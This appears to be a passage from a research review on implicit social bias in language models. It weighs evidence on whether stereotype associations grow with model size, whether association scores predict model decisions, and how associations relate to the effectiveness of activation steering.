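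Claude's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower in the counter-stereotypical round for career and family, and 2 points lower for science and arts. Gemini's was 1.7 points lower for career and family, with no clear difference for science and arts. GPT-5 showed no clear difference on either test. Cohen and Kincaid checked whether refusals could explain these results, and found that all three models gave usable answers more than 98 per cent of the time.

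GPT-5's result doesn't show that its associations are weak, because a model that sorts perfectly scores zero on this test, however strongly it associates men with careers. Better test-taking raises the score on Bai and colleagues' task and lowers it on Cohen and Kincaid's, so the two studies could show different trends with capability even if the underlying associations were identical. The three models also can't show a trend with scale, because their sizes haven't been published.

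The benchmark by Vedula and colleagues also describes people through cues instead of naming their group. For example, Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, and the model must say which of them has trouble remembering things. In the ambiguous version of each question, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. The team tested eleven models, and across the open ones, bias was more than six times higher with cues than with explicit labels. This is good evidence that indirect cues can elicit bias that models would avoid if the group were named. But recognizing that a question can't be answered is also a skill, and larger models could be better at it.

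### Evidence from word probabilities

Two older studies avoid much of the test-taking problem. They measure associations from the probabilities that models assign to words, so the models do not have to follow an instruction, sort a list or write an answer in the right format.

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) studied the early transformer families RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5. For RoBERTa and T5, it compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank of sentences such as "___ worked as a nurse", after correcting for how likely each pronoun was without the occupation. In both families, larger models had a stronger average preference for the pronoun that matched the majority of workers in the occupation. This preference is a difference in log-probabilities, so it comes much closer to measuring the strength of an association than a count of stereotyped answers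 does.

Their other test used pairs of sentences, such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time", that were identical except for the pronoun. The model had to identify whom the pronoun referred to, and it made a gender error if changing the pronoun changed its answer. Larger models made fewer gender errors, which seemed to conflict with the first test, but a larger share of their errors followed the stereotype. From the smallest model to the largest, that share was 17, 29 and 41 per cent for DeBERTa and 9, 15 and 16 per cent for T5.

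I put less weight on these shares than on the pronoun preferences, because a share can rise simply because other errors fall. If a small model makes 100 errors, 17 of them stereotyped, and a large one makes 40, 16 of them stereotyped, the share rises from 17 to 40 per cent even though the number of stereotyped errors barely changes. Errors that went *against* the stereotype are more informative. In the smallest T5, they made up 7 per cent of all errors and were nearly as common as stereotyped ones, roughly the balance that random confusion would produce. In the largest T5, they made up 1 per cent. The stereotype therefore predicted gender errors better in the largest model, though a decline in random errors could account for much of this.

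In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for associations with African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Without mentioning race, they gave a model a sentence in the dialect, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and the same sentence in standard American English. After each sentence, they measured the probabilities the model gave to adjectives that might describe the speaker.

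For each adjective, Hofmann and colleagues took the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the dialect to its probability after standard English. They averaged this over the adjectives that Americans had most often applied to Black people in a 1933 survey, such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and subtracted the average over all the other adjectives. A positive result means that the dialect raises the probability of the old stereotypes more than that of other traits. They call this covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, they replaced the sentences with direct descriptions of people as Black or White.

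Larger models showed more covert prejudice but less overt prejudice. Ten of the twelve model versions came from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, and the versions within each family had the same design and training data but different sizes. This makes the study the closest existing one to a direct test of whether larger models show stronger associations.

Hofmann and colleagues' evidence on size has two weaknesses. The top of their four size classes, above 10 billion parameters, can only have contained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those were also the only two models trained with human feedback, so the last step in the trend could reflect size, post-training or both. GPT-3.5 had much lower overt prejudice than GPT-3, its predecessor without human feedback (−0.119 against 0.135), but their covert prejudice was not reliably different (0.187 against 0.153). Human feedback could therefore explain much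 of the fall in overt prejudice in the top class, but it explains the rise in covert prejudice less well.

The other weakness is that larger models were also better at predicting text in the dialect. A model that barely recognises the dialect can't apply a stereotype about its speakers, so part of the rise may come from better recognition rather than a stronger link between the speakers and the adjectives. This matters a lot for a theory of what models learn about social groups, but less for steering, where the question is how far an indirect cue moves the output, whatever the cause.

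Given these results and the pronoun preferences, I think some stereotypes do get stronger with size in models of this kind. But the largest open model in either study had only about 3 billion parameters, so I wouldn't extend the trend to models a hundred times larger on this evidence.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

Post-training can raise an association score without changing a model's size or pretraining data. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's aligned version, which was trained to behave in line with human values. They used 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, one implicit and one explicit. In an implicit prompt, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". In the explicit version, it had to say how far it agreed that black was related to revolver and white to wallet.

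| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the explicit stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An even split in the second row would be 50 per cent. Alignment nearly removed explicit bias but added 27 points to implicit bias. Someone comparing a small base model with a large aligned one could easily mistake this effect of alignment for an effect of scale.

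Sun and colleagues attribute this to the aligned model no longer representing "black" and "white" as words about race when the context is ambiguous. To test this in the 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, they copied the internal state for "black" or "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The base model was about equally likely to give either answer, while the aligned model was 52.2 per cent less likely to answer race. Sun and colleagues suggest that training against racial stereotypes has no effect if the model doesn't represent the context as involving race.

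Two interventions give this some causal support. Replacing the internal states for the two words with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the aligned 8-billion-parameter model's implicit score from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered the score to 42.4 per cent. The second result is harder to interpret because the examples also described racial disparities at work, so they may have taught the model more than the words' racial meaning.

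Another problem with calling the original score racial bias is that it may largely reflect the old use of black and white as symbols of bad and good. When the prompt said outright that "black" and "white" were colours, the aligned model's score was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as before. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, it fell to 38.5 per cent, below an even split. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if it can plausibly be read as racial, whatever the model represents internally. That standard is defensible for judging harm, but it doesn't help to identify which association the test has measured.

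Post-training could plausibly explain some of the trend with size wherever a study compares chat models, because developers may train different sizes differently, or the same training may work better in a larger model. Llama 3 shows some sign of the latter, as the aligned 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 61.1 per cent of explicit stereotypes and the 70-billion model with only 8.1 per cent. But their implicit scores did not rise with size (97.3 per cent at 8 billion and 91.4 per cent at 70 billion, though the prompts may not have been identical). Confusion between race and colour also can't explain the results for gender, since "Julia" and "Ben" don't also name colours. And when Zhao and colleagues trained the 1- and 3-billion Llama models on human preferences about harmlessness, explicit bias fell almost to zero while implicit bias stayed within a fixed range, so alignment doesn't always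 raise implicit scores.

### Reasoning can reverse the order

Apsel and Jones also found that scores dropped when the Claude and OpenAI models reasoned before answering, but not when Gemini or Llama did. The drop was largest for the link between race and guilt, followed by gender and career, and was close to zero for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that the other uses of words such as "dark" and "fat" may explain this, which fits Sun and colleagues' account of "black" and "white".

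Reasoning may explain why the earlier studies disagree. Bai and colleagues put GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus among the models with larger implicit bias, but in Kumar and colleagues' survey, a version of GPT-4 scored 28.4 and Claude 3 Opus 24.7, both among the lowest scores. The sample prompts in the survey include the instruction "Think step-by-step", but those of Bai and colleagues do not. If reasoning lowers the scores of Claude and OpenAI models but not those of Llama, we would expect the survey to find low scores for the first two and high scores for Llama 3 70B, and it did. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 98.2 in the same survey, so the instruction may have lowered scores only for the more capable OpenAI models. The two studies also scored answers differently.

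If this is right, bias might rise with model size when models answer at once, and fall with size when they reason first and have time to notice what the task involves. Testing each size both ways would settle this with fairly little extra work, but none of these studies did so. This matters more as developers switch reasoning on by default, because a difference between an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one may then come from reasoning rather than size.

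### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The best design would start with base models from one family, all trained on the same text in the same order. The Pythia models would suit the lower end of the range, up to 12 billion parameters. The three Llama-2 base models, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, could extend the range to 70 billion.

Researchers would record log-odds instead of counting answers. They could show the model the format with a few worked examples that used neutral words, then give it the word "wedding" and compare the probabilities of "Julia" and "Ben" as the next word. Subtracting the log-odds of the two names after a meaningless word would correct for how common each name is. This measure has no ceiling, unlike a count of answers. Averaging over many names and both orders of presentation would keep one odd pairing from skewing the result.

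The same models would also need a neutral sorting task, in which the worked examples follow a rule such as Julia for tools and Ben for fruit, with the names swapped half the time. Every item has a correct answer and no stereotype favours either name, so accuracy measures the ability to do the task. Scores on Apsel and Jones's neutral words, such as "restore" and "cause", would show whether associations in general grow with size or only stereotypes do. These scores can't replace the rule-based task, because stronger associations and better test-taking would both raise them.

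Finally, the researchers would give every model the same post-training and repeat all the tests, with and without reasoning. The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation for rising scores | Stereotype log-odds in base models that sort equally well | After the same post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger associations | Rise with size | Rise remains, unless the training suppresses it |
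| Better test-taking | No rise | Still no rise among models that sort equally well |
| Post-training | No rise | A gap between sizes appears |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case the design would show how much each contributes. Researchers could also try to separate scale from capability. The Pythia developers saved copies of each model at many stages of training, so researchers could find the stage at which the 12-billion-parameter model predicted text only as well as the finished 1-billion-parameter model. If the larger model's associations were already stronger at that stage, the number of parameters would matter in its own right. If the two models' associations were equally strong, the growth would more likely come with general skill at predicting text, and a better-trained small model would probably show it too.

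## Do association scores predict what a model writes and decides?

Association scores predict behaviour mainly when the test and the behaviour involve the same concepts and take much the same form. Otherwise, the correlations are often weak and sometimes negative. This casts some doubt on the second claim of the steering hypothesis, that associations shape what a model writes and decides.

Researchers distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic measures. An intrinsic measure describes the model, usually its vectors, without reference to any task. The embedding association test is the standard example. An extrinsic measure describes what a model does in a task, such as how many more qualified women than qualified men a hiring system rejects.

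The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic measures is not always clear. If a model gives "he is an engineer" a higher probability than "she is an engineer", *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) counts the difference as extrinsic because it concerns the model's predictions, while other researchers count it as intrinsic because it involves no practical task. The prompted word association test is also hard to place. It uses only the model's output, but *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) treats answers to carefully designed prompts as a proxy for internal representations. The same paper treats the distinction between implicit and explicit bias as a separate one.

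### An untested assumption

Much early work on fairness assumed that lowering a model's intrinsic bias score would also make its behaviour fairer. Caliskan and colleagues designed the embedding association test to show that word vectors contain human-like associations, but others began using it to predict how biased a finished system would be. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined the assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* and knew of no earlier research that had confirmed it.

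They trained word vectors with two older systems, word2vec and fastText. They then made the vectors more or less stereotyped, either by removing some of the stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors closer together or further apart after training. They built each version into a system for either detecting hate speech or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the association score with the gap in the system's performance between groups. In the pronoun task, for example, a biased system makes more mistakes when the farmer in a sentence is "she".

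Across hundreds of trained models, association scores did not correlate in general with bias in the tasks. On the pronoun task, there was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec vectors but none for fastText. On English hate speech, adjusting the vectors after training produced a moderate positive correlation between the association score and the gap in how much hate speech the system caught, while changing the training text produced a moderate negative one. A higher score could therefore go with either more or less bias in the same task, which makes it a poor guide to what was driving the behaviour.

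Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, asked the same question about early transformers. They took seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and applied three debiasing methods to each, for a total of 28 models including the originals. Their three intrinsic scores all used the probabilities that models assign to stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. They then fine-tuned the models for three tasks and measured gender bias in each task. The table shows the rank correlations between the intrinsic scores, taken before fine-tuning, and the bias measured in the tasks. A value of 1 means both measures rank the models identically, and −1 means the rankings are reversed.

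| Task | Score from the words naming the group | Score from the other words | Score from all words, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an occupation from a biography | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Only the 0.53 and the 0.30 were statistically significant, and even these are less certain than they look because the 28 models are variants of seven originals. Delobelle and colleagues compared five models and also found that some intrinsic measures were strongly related to bias in predicting occupations, while others were much less related.

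The correlations were probably weak partly because the models learned new associations during fine-tuning, after Kaneko and colleagues had taken the intrinsic scores. The researchers measured bias every 500 steps and saw it rise in all three tasks, even in models they had debiased beforehand. The fine-tuning data contained far more masculine words than feminine ones, and its labels could also encode stereotypes. But new learning can't be the whole explanation, because retaking the intrinsic scores after fine-tuning raised only three of the nine correlations and left just one significant.

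### Were the tests measuring the same association?

Orgad and Belinkov showed that the text used to measure intrinsic bias can determine whether that measure correlates with extrinsic bias. They used classifiers that predict occupations from biographies, trained on the original biographies or on versions altered to reduce gender bias. Their intrinsic measure was how easily one could extract gender from the classifier's internal states. It accounted for more than half of the variation in one extrinsic measure of bias when measured on the biographies (r² = 0.567, a correlation of about 0.75), but almost none when measured on sentences from WinoBias, a set of pronoun puzzles about occupations (r² = 0.025).

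Extrinsic measures have the same weakness. In the original test set, the gap in the classifier's precision between women and men had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in an occupation. After Orgad and Belinkov balanced the number of women and men in each occupation, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method, although the classifier had not changed. A low correlation between an association score and a behaviour may therefore reflect an unreliable measure of the behaviour.

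In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that one of the association tests in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment measured a different gender stereotype from the pronoun task. The test concerned school subjects, such as associating boys with mathematics and girls with literature, while the pronoun task concerned jobs, such as associating men with medicine and women with secretarial work. A system could have one stereotype without the other.

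Katô and Miyao took the words for the association test from the pronoun task, then trained 45 sets of word vectors with different levels of bias. Correlations between the association score and bias in the pronoun task ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard word lists.

This is good evidence that mismatched concepts caused much of the earlier failure. It also comes closer than most of these studies to showing cause and effect, because changing the associations of particular words changed how the system handled those words. In the matched condition, Katô and Miyao used words from the pronoun task and their close neighbours to make the vectors more or less stereotyped. With the standard lists, they altered words about other subjects.

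Matching did not help with hate speech, where correlations with the matched association test ranged only from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the system's decision depends on more than the links between individual words. Working out whether "he" refers to the physician or the secretary is much closer to what the association test measures. Even on that task, vectors with an association score of zero left a performance gap of about 0.1 in favour of stereotyped sentences.

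### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Most people now use a language model by prompting it, which leaves its weights unchanged. Kaneko and colleagues' explanation suggests that associations should predict behaviour better in this case, because the model isn't trained on new data that could change those associations.

Two studies suggest that association scores predict what a model decides. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found that intrinsic gender bias in Mistral, Falcon and Llama models was highly correlated with their choices when asked which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. The correlation remained strong when the models were first prompted to be fair or biased. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) extended the comparison to question answering and more social groups. It found strong correlations for gender, age, appearance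 and socioeconomic status, and moderate ones for nationality, religion and sexual orientation. None of the debiasing prompts it tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

These correlations are less surprising because the weights are the same on both sides of the comparison, and *Bias after Prompting* also used the same metric for both. If a prompt lowered every model's bias by the same amount, the correlation would not change, so a high correlation doesn't show that prompts have no effect. We therefore can't use these results to judge how steerable the models are.

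According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Ma and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure a model's sentiment towards neutral words, and found that the scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later generated.

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, used the probabilities of words. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "These words are associated: man and", and recorded its raw scores for a fixed list of possible next words, such as math, algebra, poetry and art. They then applied the softmax function to that list alone:

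p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / sum of exp(z(u, t)) over every word u in the list

Here t is the word in the prompt, v is a candidate next word, and z is the model's raw score. The result measures how strongly the model links "man" with "math" relative to the alternatives on the list.

To test the measure, they used it to predict how Mistral-7B-Instruct would rate the pleasantness of 398 words from one to five. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the model's ratings. They also predicted whether two other models would classify phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. These predictions scored 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such reviews, where random guesses would score 0.5.

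However, people's ratings predicted the models' answers as well or better. They correlated with Mistral-7B-Instruct's ratings at 0.89, and people's labels for the film reviews scored 0.93 and 0.92. The measure may therefore succeed partly because the models' answers reflect which words almost everyone finds pleasant. A harder test would be to predict which words a model and people rate differently.

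Hodel and colleagues also compared words within a single model, and most of the words had no social content. Testing the steering hypothesis requires comparing models to see whether a stronger link between two concepts leads one model to behave differently from another.

None of these studies establishes that distances between vectors inside a current large model predict its output. Hodel and colleagues' measure comes from the output layer, so it is closer to a behavioural association than a geometric one. In the two Llama models that Velmurugan studied, geometry was only weakly related to behaviour.

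### GPT-4's word pairs and decisions

Bai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 is the most direct evidence that a prompted association test predicts decisions. They asked GPT-4 to complete a word-pairing task and then make a related decision. For gender and careers, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management.

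To measure the relationship, Bai and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of a discriminatory decision = constant + b × word-pairing score

The paper's estimate of b was 0.986, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.753 to 1.219. Since e^0.986 is about 2.68, each extra unit of the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. The paper calls this an increase in the "chance", but the figure applies to the odds. One unit is the difference between an even split and a fully stereotyped answer. If GPT-4 made a discriminatory decision 50 per cent of the time after an even split, it would do so about 73 per cent of the time after a fully stereotyped answer, with a confidence interval from 68 to 77 per cent.

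Bai and colleagues also found that the word-pairing score predicted decisions better than an embedding score did. But the embedding score came from a separate OpenAI model, so this result is only weak evidence about GPT-4's internal geometry. A fair comparison of the two scores would need vectors from the model that makes the decisions.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so the pairings it had already written could influence its decision. A model that has just put Julia's name beside "wedding" several times may give her the wedding workshop partly because that fits what it has already written.

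Bai and colleagues combined the tasks deliberately. Researchers who study people test whether those with higher scores behave differently, so each score and behaviour must come from the same person. GPT-4, however, has the same weights in every run. If it scores 0.9 on a stereotype in one run and 0.3 in the next, its stored association can't have weakened, so the difference must come from the wording, the word lists or chance.

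Comparisons between stereotypes are more informative, since GPT-4 could well have a stronger association for one stereotype than another. However, the regression has only one predictor and a constant, so it mixes differences between stereotypes with differences between runs. The figure of 2.68 could come largely from GPT-4 being consistent with its earlier answers. That would be an interesting case of implicit steering through the context, but it would not show that stored associations predict decisions.

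Bai and colleagues' main experiment, in which eight models did the two tasks separately, avoids this problem. The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each task, but the exceptions differed. They showed no bias about Asian or Hispanic names when pairing words, but made biased decisions about both groups. For Buddhism and body weight, they showed bias when pairing words but no significant bias in their decisions. The trends with model size also differed between the tasks.

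Some of these mismatches may again come from comparing different concepts. The word-pairing test for Asian and Hispanic names used negative words, while the hiring decision was about job status. A model could link a group with low-status work but not with negative words.

### Strong associations and nearly equal scores

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that studies reporting stronger links between intrinsic and extrinsic bias have mostly examined generated text, and less often structured decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) fills part of this gap by testing eight recent models on a large set of controlled decisions.

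The experiment used Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. To measure association, Abdullah X gave each model only a surname and asked it to divide 100 points of probability among universities or schools of different status. In the decision tasks, the models scored applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of legitimate evidence, and Abdullah X changed only the name. The table shows how much higher the models rated elite surnames than common ones.

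| Model | Extra points for high status | Extra decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations and almost no difference in their decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest effect on decisions and one of the weakest associations. For five of the eight models, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, a limit that Abdullah X had set in advance.

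Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.201. This is weak evidence, since a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.065. Nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, and correlations are hard to detect when one of the two quantities barely varies. The near-zero effects are stronger evidence than the correlations because they show that a large association can have almost no effect on a decision.

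The models seem to have taken names into account, but not in a way that favoured elite surnames. Qwen scored profiles with a surname lower than those without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An elite advantage also did not reliably appear when Abdullah X removed the explicit weights for each kind of evidence and asked for an overall judgement.

These results are limited because the association test measured the models' answers rather than their internal states, and the profiles were synthetic. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and try the prompts in English, but the experiment went over budget.

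*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) also found little connection across models between scores on an association test and altruistic behaviour. The correlation was 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Mistral-nemo scored 0.96 on the association test but behaved altruistically only 48 per cent of the time. The correlation may understate the relationship, because 42 per cent of the models scored above 0.9 on the association test, leaving little room for differences among them. A pilot with eight models had found a correlation of −0.63, so a sample that small can be very misleading.

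### Relative and absolute decisions

Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a relative decision, dividing two roles between two people, whereas Abdullah X asked for an absolute one, a separate score for each applicant. Bai and colleagues chose relative decisions because psychologists had found that they reveal people's implicit bias better than absolute ones do.

GPT-4 also did an absolute version of the task, writing a single profile and answering yes or no to an assignment. It was less biased than in the relative task. For favourable assignments, the average ratio of "yes" to "no" was about the same for marginalised groups (0.97) as for others (0.93). Some bias remained for unfavourable assignments, where the ratio was 0.85 for marginalised groups and 0.59 for others.

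A relative decision can turn a small preference into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose a model's log-odds of saying that a candidate suits a management job are 3.5 for Ben and 3.0 for Julia. Asked about each separately, it says "yes" 97 per cent of the time for Ben and 95 per cent for Julia, a gap that most studies would miss. If it must choose one of them and the same difference of 0.5 sets the log-odds of its choice, it chooses Ben 62 per cent of the time, or every time if it always gives its most likely answer. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same association could lead a model to treat two people almost equally in one format and very unequally in another.

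The word-pairing task is itself a relative decision, because the model must write one of two names beside each word. The test and the decision in Bai and colleagues' experiment therefore shared a format as well as a subject. Dividing workshops between Julia and Ben is almost the same task as word pairing, with a short story added. This similarity makes the test more useful for predicting such choices, but it weakens the case that the score would predict behavior less like the test.

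The two experiments also used different models, groups and subjects. GPT-4 wrote its own profiles and had little else to base its choice on, while Abdullah X's models had detailed evidence about each applicant. Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no version suggests that format explains part of the contrast, but doesn't show how much. A direct test would be to give Abdullah X's models two equally qualified applicants with different surnames and make them choose one.

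Psychologists have also disagreed about whether people's scores on the human test predict their behaviour, and the results are mixed. Bai and colleagues agree with those who think it more useful to ask under what conditions the two are related than whether they are. For language models, the best-supported condition is that the test and the behaviour involve the same concept, since Katô and Miyao varied whether the concepts matched while keeping the task fixed. The evidence that a shared format matters is more circumstantial, and the evidence that it matters whether the decision is relative comes mainly from one comparison in GPT-4.

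If those conditions are right, an association could strongly affect a forced choice between two equally good options but have almost no effect when the model scores each option against detailed evidence. A steering method that relied on associations would then work best on close decisions, regardless of model size.

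## Why might a stronger association make a model easier to steer, or harder?

A stronger association can make a model easier or harder to steer, depending on whether the steering goes with the association or against it. If a model strongly links weddings with Julia, mentioning a wedding will make it much more likely to write "Julia", but the same link will make it harder to get the model to write "Ben" beside the wedding words. Researchers have mostly studied these two situations separately. The best arguments for "easier" come from work on steering vectors, and the best for "harder" from work on prompts that contradict what a model learned in training.

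### A direction that the output layer can read

The simplest argument for "easier" is that a steering vector works by amplifying something the model already represents. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa turns this idea into a measurement. Billa takes the internal state partway through the layers and applies the model's final readout to it, as if that layer were the last one. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which it gives the right answer:

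A(ℓ) = (prompts for which the top token in W·LN(h_ℓ) is the correct answer) / (all prompts)

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, and W·LN is the model's usual final readout. One concept was the continent, with "Europe" and "Asia" as the possible answers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the readout at the best layer gave the right word for 74 of 180 prompts, an accessibility of 0.41. Guessing would score almost zero because the readout chooses among about 256,000 tokens.

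A concept might also be present in a form that the output layer can't read. To check for this, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the state before the readout. Comparing the two scores gives three cases:

- The concept is *absent* from a layer if even the trained network can't recover it. No steering method should work there.
- It is *present but not readable* if the network succeeds and the plain readout fails. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the network could complete sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," 91 per cent of the time, but the plain readout scored zero until layer 18. An ordinary steering vector, the difference between two average states, has little effect in this case, though more complex methods might work.
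- It is *readable* if the plain readout succeeds. Adding an ordinary steering vector should then change the answer.

The middle case is the least certain. The network has about 2.4 million parameters and trains on 80 per cent of the prompts, so it may learn some of the answers itself instead of finding them in the state.

The reason readability should matter is that the readout is close to linear. If C(h) stands for the scores that the readout gives to state h, and d is the steering vector, then

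C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Suppose the state alone gives "Europe" a score of 7 and "Asia" a score of 4, and the vector alone gives them −1 and 5. The steered scores are 6 and 9, so the log-odds of "Asia" against "Europe" go from −3 to 3. If the vector had given both words a score near zero, the answer would have stayed the same, however well the vector separated the two kinds of prompt inside the model. (These numbers are invented.)

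Billa found an example of the second outcome in Gemma-2-2B. The vector for odd and even numbers gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than "odd", and steering with it had almost no effect, even though the concept's accessibility was a moderate 0.27.

The approximation skips every layer between the point of steering and the output, which limits what it can explain. In the four transformers that Billa compared, including Llama-3.1-8B, accessibility was zero for the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers. But when Bigelow and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model towards personas such as psychopathy, layer 12 of 32 worked best, which is less than 40 per cent of the way through the model. The later layers must have converted the added vector into a change in the answer. Accessibility at the steered layer therefore can't be necessary for every kind of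 steering, though it may be necessary for moving a model from one specific word to another.

### How well does accessibility predict steering?

Billa tested 24 concepts in the same format, each with two possible answers, such as metal or wood. For each concept, Billa built an ordinary steering vector towards one answer, added it on prompts whose answer was the other one, and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. Across concepts, the rank correlation between peak accessibility and the largest rise was between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models.

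Part of this correlation comes from concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation also depended on the uniform format. When Billa compared concepts from tasks as different as arithmetic and geography, it was only 0.18 and not significant.

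Gender is a difficult case for this account. Billa lists it as a failure, with an accessibility of 0.50 but a rise of only 0.012, and explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. This is hard to accept, because 0.4 is on the steep part of the S-curve, where a push should have nearly its largest effect. The paper's full list of concepts also gives a rise of 0.151 for gender in Gemma-2-2B, one of the larger effects. The study's evidence on its most relevant social concept is therefore unclear.

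Accessibility is also an imperfect measure of an association's strength, because it depends heavily on whether the model answers the prompt correctly. Across five kinds of task, Gemma-2-2B's accessibility at the best layer ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts it answered correctly and from 0 to 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. A larger model that answers more prompts correctly would score higher for that reason alone. The measure also counts only whether the correct answer ranks first, so a narrow lead scores the same as a wide one.

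### The results across Pythia sizes

Billa repeated the test on five Pythia models. Two of the original 25 concepts dropped out because a target word took more than one token.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak accessibility | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| "Steerable" concepts, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in target probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
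| Correlation of accessibility with steering effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Accessibility and the number of steerable concepts both rise with model size, then level off from 2.8 billion parameters. But a concept counts as "steerable" here if its peak accessibility exceeds 0.1, so the number of steerable concepts is derived from accessibility and doesn't measure how often steering succeeds.

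The third row shows the steering effect, which gives much weaker support for a trend. The paper describes a 3.4-fold increase, from 0.011 to 0.037, but all of it occurs between the two smallest models. The 410-million-parameter model had the largest average effect of the five. Between that model and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accessibility rose by more than half, but the steering effect did not increase overall. The effects are also measured as changes in probability, so they depend on each model's starting probability.

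Every answer in these tests is a single token, because the logit lens scores one token at a time. Billa suggests applying the lens to the first token of a longer answer or at each step of generation, but hasn't tested either idea systematically. Most behaviour that people want to steer, such as flattery or a preference in a long conversation, has no single correct next token.

### Why a learned link could amplify a push

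Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a more formal reason to expect strong associations to help. They study a simplified model that has learned the probability of each next word perfectly, and in which every context belongs to one concept. For a word z and a target concept such as joy, they define

M(z) = average log-probability of z after joyful contexts − average log-probability of z after other contexts

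M(z) directly measures how strongly the model links the word z with the concept. Under their assumptions, adding m times the steering vector raises the word's logit by m·M(z), plus a constant that is the same for every word. Suppose "laughter" has a probability of 8 per cent after joyful contexts and 2 per cent after others. M is then ln 4, and steering with m = 1 multiplies the odds of "laughter" against a neutral word by 4. In a model where the probability was 32 per cent after joyful contexts and still 2 per cent after others, M would be ln 16, and the same steering would multiply the odds by 16.

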